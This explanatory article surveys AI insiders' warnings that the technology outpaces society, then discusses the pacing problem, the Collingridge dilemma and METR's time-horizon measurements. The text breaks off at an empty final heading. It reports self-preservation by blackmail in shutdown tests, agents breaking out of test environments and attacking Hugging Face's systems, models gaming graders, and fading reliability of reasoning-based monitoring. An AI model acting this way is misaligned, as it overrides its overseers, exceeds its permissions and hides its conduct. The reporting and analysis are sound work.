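# Warnings from AI insiders that the technology is outpacing society's ability to manage it: the argument, the evidence and the disputes

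## Who has warned, and what they said

Since 2023 a growing number of people who build or used to build artificial intelligence have said publicly that it is advancing faster than society can learn to manage it. Among them are a Nobel laureate, the chief executive of one leading AI company, the chief scientist of another, and several researchers who resigned over the matter. "Insider" here means anyone who works or has worked at an AI company, or in a government post dealing with AI. Insiders agree much more that trouble is coming than on what form it will take. Some warn of lost jobs and cybercrime, some of dictatorship, and some of human extinction.

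### Models, agents and alignment

Most of the warnings concern large language models, the kind of system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers that together turn text into a guess about what comes next. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program feeds the network text, compares its guess about each next word or piece of a word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers so that the guess would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times, over a large part of what people have written. In post-training, people or other AI models grade the network's answers, and the program makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers also train newer models on hard problems with checkable answers, and these models come to write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. Nobody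 writes the rules that the finished model follows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI "is grown more than designed" and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop. A user sets a goal, and the model writes out an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which writes the next action, and the loop repeats until the task is done. A person reads a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent can send email, spend money or log in to other computers with nobody approving the individual steps. When insiders talk about growing autonomy, they mean that agents are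 taking more and more of these unapproved steps.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend and to act on acceptable values. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. An incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, illustrates the difference. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. When he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research, he generally means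 value alignment. He says the basic difficulty is that more capable systems keep meeting situations their training did not cover.

### The early warnings, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away but changed his mind. Hinton has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team whom the company had forced out, was angry and asked why Hinton had kept quiet during a decade of influence at Google, especially after the company ousted the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020. She said it was a privilege to skip past the discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual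 pornography that were already hurting people.

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its work on aligning future systems, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, current and former employees of AI companies asked in the "Right to Warn" letter for the freedom to criticise those companies. Steven Adler, who had spent four years on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left the previous November. He called himself "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and said that no company had a solution to alignment.

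### January to April 2026

Dario Amodei gave the longest of the warnings in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 while he was serving as chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it.

Amodei began the essay by defining "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might arrive in one to two years, and very probably within a few. One reason was that models had improved steadily over about a decade as developers added computing power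 and training. The other was that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, which sped up the building of its successors. He acknowledged that the trend might break, and that some or all of the dangers might never materialise.

He then imagined a national security adviser learning that 50 million such geniuses had appeared somewhere in 2027, and grouped the adviser's worries into five categories.

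The first is that the systems themselves turn on people. Amodei argues that models already show many strange behaviours that nobody planned, that some fraction of such behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this could be enough for disaster. He rejects the idea that training models to obey makes this impossible. He also rejects the older argument that training must produce a hunger for power, which he thinks mistakes a neat chain of reasoning for proof. As evidence for his own view, he cites laboratory tests in which Claude, when told it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Models from other companies often did the same. Critics object that the testers had built a trap. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only in hindsight. That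 is a fair reply to the charge that such tests are meaningless, though it leaves open how often the behaviour would occur outside them.

Amodei's second heading is mass destruction by individuals, above all with biological weapons. Very few people have had both the skill to make a plague and the wish to release one, and he fears models that could coach an untrained person through the work step by step. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested to him that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He takes seriously the objection that most people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project of many months, but he would not rely on it, because one person with that patience would be enough.

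The third heading covers the use of obedient AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas armed drones and automated surveillance would not. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democratic governments that might turn such tools on their own citizens, then non-democratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

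The remaining two are economic disruption and a group of indirect effects. Amodei repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he worried that private fortunes could grow so large that ordinary citizens would lose their political leverage. The indirect effects include reckless changes to human biology and people letting an AI system direct their every move. He still thought the odds were good, provided that people acted decisively.

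Two departures followed in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that his work there included research on why models flatter their users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, posted on 9 February, Sharma declared the world "in peril". His argument was more moral than technical, and Business Today (2026) quotes the letter's central line, that "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world". Sharma also said that the peril came from a "whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI, so his letter is weak support for any particular claim about what AI systems can do.

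Zoe Hitzig's complaint was much narrower and did not depend on forecasts about superhuman machines. Writing in The New York Times two days later, the former OpenAI researcher objected to the company's plan to sell advertising in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she argued that advertising built on that record could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent", as quoted by BBC News. She also feared that the pursuit of engagement was already eroding OpenAI's principles.

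In April 2026 Business Insider published interviews with five former insiders:

- Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who had worked for years on technology policy.
- Mo Gawdat, once chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects.
- Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and who then led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*.
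- Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind researcher who had studied how a trained system can end up pursuing a goal its designers did not intend.

Business Insider's *How AI could destroy - or save - humanity* reports a shared picture of systems that "grow more capable, more autonomous and harder to control". It describes hopes for medicine, education and science, as well as fears of inequality, cybercrime and lost jobs. This range is unsurprising because the group includes AI researchers and people from business and cybersecurity.

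Mundie told Business Insider that AI could improve lives fastest in healthcare and education, and that others could use it for propaganda and cyber warfare. He thinks AI has gone from being a tool to something like an independent intelligence, according to a summary of the interviews in SOURCE // NEWS's *Superintelligence*. He sees governance as the central problem. Countries may agree on "architectures of trust", by which he means common ways of establishing which systems deserve to be relied on, or they may drift apart and wall their systems off from one another.

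Gawdat, too, thinks that AI is more than software, but he sees the largest near-term danger in what people will tell it to do. Techflie's *Former Google X exec warns the AI era will break the old rules* (2026) lists his examples as persuasion, misinformation, surveillance, cyber conflict and automated warfare. He also expects upheaval in employment severe enough to force society to rethink capitalism. In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said that the best people in any occupation would keep their work "for a while", and that chief executives pleased with their savings on staff would find their own jobs at risk.

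### September 2026

The September warnings followed incidents over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

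Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. He recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Three years later, he expects jumps in capability at least as large over the next few years. OpenAI's internal results also give him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. He worries that no one is prepared for the consequences.

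Pachocki argues that developers can build more than they can verify. They have two main ways to train for alignment, and each has a known weakness. They can reward a model for behaving well, which works on average but can fail in situations that the training did not cover. Or they can steer it toward the well-behaved characters in the text it learned from, but later training on very hard tasks may teach it to bend its respectable-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. Developers lack a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, so they have to check by observing the model. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main way of doing this, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable.

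Pachocki says the best argument he knows against slowing down is that defenders will need powerful, well-aligned AI of their own, because other people's AI systems will soon threaten all but the most secure computers and perhaps help create engineered pathogens. He accepts this argument but says it doesn't excuse recklessness. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

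Pachocki says that OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but in the next paragraph he says that he does not necessarily think a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively. Meanwhile, on 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

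Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, two days after the essay. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. On X, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources, and he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives express fear in private but tone this down for the press. More than 100 million people saw the posts within days, while Sharma's post had drawn about one million views in its first 48 hours.

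Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them well and keep going on the theory that no rival would be as careful. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, not fake. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also disclosed that he had given up his unvested equity, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His accusation of irresponsibility therefore rests on the race itself and where he expects it to lead, rather than on any report of hidden misconduct.

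People had resigned like this before, but senior colleagues still in their jobs had not publicly agreed with them. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He credited Anthropic with a sincere effort. But in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces, he wrote that the company still had no "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

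Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and nobody has a scientific method for setting such odds. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The comparison is loose because the survey's questions, unlike Hubinger's estimate, set no ten-year limit. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan describes the current state of work he leads, and it does not depend on whether his number is right.

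Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would misuse the technology or build it less safely. According to Marks, developers cannot program AI systems to behave as they would like, and they have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that make a system robustly safe. He wrote that the plan, so far as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align the current ones. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton,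 called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

### Different dangers, different remedies

The feared outcomes would have different causes. Gawdat's collapse in employment could come from AI systems that work exactly as their buyers want, and Amodei's dictator with an army of drones would want perfectly obedient machines. Extinction through loss of control, which Hubinger and Marks fear, requires systems that do what nobody asked. An incident in which agents break out of a test is therefore evidence for the warning about loss of control but is almost irrelevant to the labour market. A breakthrough in making AI follow orders would ease Hubinger's fear but might make Amodei's third worry worse. Pachocki doubts that these risks will stay separate, because he thinks an agent that criminals have trained to do harm is likely to go beyond what they intended.

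The speakers also ask for different responses. Hinton signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Three months later Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. He asked for laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, stricter rules if stronger evidence of danger appears, and a ban on selling advanced chips to China to give democracies time to build more carefully. Pachocki goes further than Amodei and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. He also wants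 governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Marks reported that many employees of AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions" but did not specify a law. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei and Coxon describe the race between companies in much the same terms, but Amodei sees it as a reason for careful developers to stay in front, while Coxon left the industry because of it.

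## What it means for AI to outpace society

The insiders fear different disasters, but most of their warnings are versions of one argument:

1. The capability and autonomy of AI systems are growing fast.
2. Methods for controlling these systems are not keeping up.
3. AI will speed up its own development.
4. Institutions, such as legislatures, courts, regulators and schools, adapt too slowly.
5. Diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use across firms, agencies and households, will not be slow enough to give institutions the time they need.

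The conclusion is that serious harm may come before protection does. Few people assert all five premises. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) describes a fear that rapid advances will outpace the ability to develop AI safely, which covers premises 1 and 2 but leaves out law and society.

### Which warnings need which premises

A warning about jobs depends most on premise 5, and does not depend on premises 2 or 3. An AI system displaces a bookkeeper only after an employer adopts it. If employers took thirty years to do so, most of today's bookkeepers would retire first.

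A warning about cybercrime also need not assume that AI will improve itself. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Slow adoption of AI across society would do little to reduce this risk, because a few attackers are enough to launch widespread attacks.

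Extinction within this decade is a much larger claim, and it usually does need premise 3. Anyone who expects it has to explain how AI gets from today's systems to ones that could overpower humanity in about three years, and the usual explanation is that AI will do the research. Coxon's warning takes this form. According to The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026), he urged workers not to underestimate self-improving superintelligence. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they give AI speeding up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. A person can argue for extinction this decade without premise 3 by claiming that current trends are already fast enough, or that a much weaker system could help someone start a catastrophic pandemic.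 A warning of extinction with no date may not need premise 3 either.

| Warning | 1. Fast progress | 2. Lagging control | 3. AI speeds up AI | 4. Slow institutions | 5. Diffusion gives too little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, and much depends on it |
| Cybercrime | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Easily met: a few attackers are enough |
| Dictatorship using obedient AI | Yes | No | No | Yes | Easily met: one government is enough |
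| Extinction this decade through loss of control | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Easily met: one company is enough |

Each additional premise gives the argument another way to be wrong. If someone gave each of the five premises an 80% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. But the premises are not independent, because if AI does speed up its own development, capability grows faster and both safety researchers and legislators have less time to respond. The combined probability is therefore higher than 33%, and people who disagree about premise 3 will tend to disagree about most of the others.

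### Three senses of "outpacing"

In the weakest sense, AI outpaces society when institutions have not yet created the protections that today's systems call for. Such a gap is common and may have little to do with AI. Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, reports that the US official Sean Cairncross thinks AI has exposed long-standing security problems rather than created new ones.

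A stronger claim is that the gap between AI and institutions is growing. Three security leaders told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI is finding software bugs faster than anyone can fix them. That claim is easy to interpret because finding and fixing can both be counted in bugs. Other comparisons often lack a common unit. Researchers can measure AI capability by the length of the tasks a model completes, but nobody measures a legislature that way, and "the gap is growing" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to count.

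In the third sense, AI outpaces society when protection time is longer than warning time. Both start with credible notice of a danger. Warning time ends at the first serious harm, and protection time ends when working safeguards are in place.

A hypothetical country has 24 unsecured water plants. It learns that in 9 months an AI tool will let ordinary criminals shut down any plant that is still unsecured. Its engineers can secure one plant a month, so 15 plants remain unsecured when the tool arrives, and the last will not be safe for another 15 months. AI has outpaced this country even though the number of unsecured plants fell every month, because securing them all takes 24 months and the country had only 9.

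A regulator can also fall further behind without any harm to the public. Suppose that companies submit ten new AI products a month to a regulator that can review only six, so the backlog grows by four every month. If the regulator can recognise the one or two dangerous products and reviews those before they go on sale, the public comes to no harm. But people disagree about whether anyone can recognise a dangerous frontier model in advance.

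The country with the water plants could do better by securing the most important plants first, hiring more engineers or delaying the tool. Much of the public discussion of AI and cybersecurity in 2026 was about these two clocks. In June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models capable of overwhelming the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). In August, more than 100 companies described a narrow "defenders' window" for strengthening security (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Cairncross says governments are "buying time", meaning that they are trying to lengthen the warning. The warnings from the agencies and companies are forecasts by people with an interest in cyber defence, but they can at least be checked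 against events.

Notice also helps little until people believe it. If the invented country spends four of its nine months arguing about whether the tool is real, it has five left. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

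### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and oversight to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem from a time when nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics were among the main worries. In the introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy law to explain how the problem arises. Legislators write rules for current technology, engineers change the technology, and the wording of the rules no longer fits.

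Gary Marchant, a law professor, argues in his chapter that the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law is widening. Computing power grew exponentially for decades and DNA sequencing improved similarly, while legislatures, agencies and courts became slower to react. One of his examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied a set of requirements to the existing ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

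Marchant argues that law and ethics are falling further behind technology. This does not show that protection will arrive after harm, because a slow legislature can still act in time if the danger develops slowly. In the foreword, Peter French goes further and predicts that if people let the lag increase, it will grow exponentially until law and ethics are irrelevant, but he offers no measurement to support this. Marchant thinks the lag can be reduced. His suggestions include faster rule-making, laws that expire on a set date, and regulation by broad principles instead of technical detail.

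More recent writers have applied the idea to AI. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) depict frontier capability as growing exponentially while oversight grows linearly. Their graph is conceptual and does not plot measurements of either. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that comparing two speeds is not enough, because investment, infrastructure, capability, adoption and governance can each run ahead of the others. On this view, some mismatches have little to do with slow lawmaking, such as when investment grows faster than AI raises productivity.

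Askland rejects the idea that law could ignore a technology until it is nearly ready for public use, because technologies become "locked in". Once other systems depend on a technology, changing it may be difficult or impossible, even when a different design would clearly have been better.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge based his argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) on that difficulty. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

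Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it. Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. The harms are now clear, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too.

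The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem overlap but are different problems, although *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as "simply a restatement" of the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. On the two clocks, ignorance delays the notice, and dependence on the technology lengthens the time from notice to protection. The invented country might have needed 6 months instead of 24 if it had started before every plant ran on the same software.

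To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling list his signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Large AI data centres have all of these. A company can withdraw an AI model from its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge also thought that competition makes correction harder by narrowing the options people consider, which fits what insiders say about the race between AI companies.

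Croy objects that this advice requires the foresight that Collingridge says people lack. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy answers that people can predict some effects better than others. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of the car.

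Past technologies also give reason to doubt the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road but could clean them up later because they understood what exhaust fumes do. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were poorly understood but strongly controlled, because competent organisations ran the systems and built in several layers of safety. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible. It also places AI among technologies so loosely defined that rules covering everything under the name may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

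This record is more reassuring about some of the insiders' warnings than about others. Password theft is a familiar harm with known remedies, and society can recover even if it applies them late. Losing control of systems more capable than people would be a new kind of harm, and society might not have a chance to repair it afterward.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company trains a model that can break into most computers and never releases it. The model has not spread, and the public may not know it exists. Institutions are still behind, because the only safeguard is the company's decision to withhold the model, which it can reverse. Thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. The company could also use it to build a stronger successor. Withholding the model gives institutions more time to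 prepare but does not remove the danger, and whether they prepare soon enough depends on how long the model stays secret.

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot whose modest abilities never improve, and no rules apply to it. Premise 1 is false in this case, yet the chatbot could still do a great deal of harm by flattering people, giving them bad medical advice or selling advertisers what they tell it in confidence. Institutions are behind, and some protection is already late. The gap need not be growing, though, because the technology isn't improving and regulators have a chance to catch up.

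The last case is a country with no AI statute. Its courts apply existing fraud and negligence law to AI, and its companies test their products because they expect to lose lawsuits if they do not. AI has not outpaced this country's ability to manage ordinary harms, even though a count of AI laws would place it far behind. A neighbour with a long AI act that nobody enforces may be worse off. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter companies from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue.

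### Ungoverned, ungovernable and out of control

"Ungoverned", "ungovernable" and "out of control" describe different problems, though people often use them interchangeably. AI is ungoverned where people could apply effective rules to it but don't. It is ungovernable if no available rule or institution would work. An AI system is out of control when people cannot correct or stop what it is doing now.

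The February attack that GAO describes exploited security that was ungoverned in this sense, since strong passwords and a second login check are ordinary precautions. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who argue more generally that people can test language models and largely control their risks with established security measures and policy choices. This is a good answer to the claim that AI hacking is ungovernable, but a weaker one to Marks's claim that no known method makes an AI system robustly safe, because his concern extends to systems far more capable than today's.

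Even if Marks is right, governments can still govern AI that nobody knows how to control by forbidding anyone to build it. Hinton signed a 2025 statement calling for such a ban. Whether states could enforce the ban depends more on inspectors, chips and treaties than on alignment.

The phrase "out of control" can describe a situation as well as a machine. The idea predates modern AI, and Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, examined technology out of control as a theme in political thought. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports Coxon's fear that the AI race is "spinning out of control". A race could be out of control in this sense if no company felt able to slow down alone, even if every model obeyed its owner perfectly.

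## How fast AI systems are gaining capability and autonomy

The claim that AI is gaining capability fast rests more on one chart than on anything else. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, first published the chart in March 2025. It plots the length of the software tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates, and shows that length growing exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the chart also helped start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

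### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart's unit is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt a task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
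2. It gives a model the same instructions and tools and runs it on each task six times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked that program.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

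Here t is the time people take and p is the model's chance of success, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. β sets how far the odds fall each time the task doubles in length, and for a given β, a more capable model has a larger α. When p is one half, the logarithm of the odds is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from 5 minutes to 10 lowers the odds by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10.

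A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, measured by how long it takes people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below even. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

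### From one hour to 27

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, nearly three and a half working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about one hour.

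The horizon grew from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or roughly one every 4.2 months. At METR's faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have grown about 47-fold.

The two rates differ partly because the endpoints come from different tests. METR measured the one-hour horizon on its original tasks and the 27-hour horizon on a set with much longer tasks, and the same model can get a different horizon on a different set. When it enlarged an earlier set in January, METR (2026) warned that it could not directly compare growth rates between the old and new versions over the whole period, and called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". METR also plots models by release date, so the number of months between two publications only approximates the time between the models. Both rates are much faster than a doubling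 every seven months.

Growth that looks exponential can also be the early part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that without one, small differences in the data would put the ceiling of a fitted S-curve almost anywhere. This is a reason not to predict a ceiling yet, but it doesn't rule one out.

### If a model has to succeed more often

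A 50% success rate would be too low for most employers in work such as bookkeeping. METR also calculates horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, and the other rows of this table are calculated from its formula.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
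|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The same curve would put the horizon for 99% success at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. In response to the complaint about the 50% bar, METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. On that evidence, requiring more reliability shortens the horizons without slowing their growth much. If the newest models' curves had the same slope as GPT-5's, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would mean about five hours at 80%. But slopes vary between models. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a much smaller gap than GPT-5's.

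The gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons also gives evidence about how it fails. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task lengthened by its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the reported 20, but 44 minutes for GPT-5, whose measured horizon was only 25. GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant risk would explain, which fits METR's finding that it failed some tasks on every attempt. Running such an agent again would not help on those tasks, but a user could learn which ones not to give it.

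### Few long tasks

METR's evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the newest models. Its January 2026 task set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours on that set was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but their human times are also mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

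*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results to test how much errors in the human times matter. Systematic errors as large as the differences between individual workers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

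An error that grew with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger workers. Those workers would have finished the long tasks sooner than ordinary professionals, so METR would be underestimating both the length of those tasks and the growth.

Even a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months at METR's current rate.

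Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question what a doubling of the time horizon means. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result makes some of the progress after GPT-4, which had a 4-minute horizon, look less impressive than the chart suggests. It affects the growth since March 2025 less, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

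### Clean tasks and messy work

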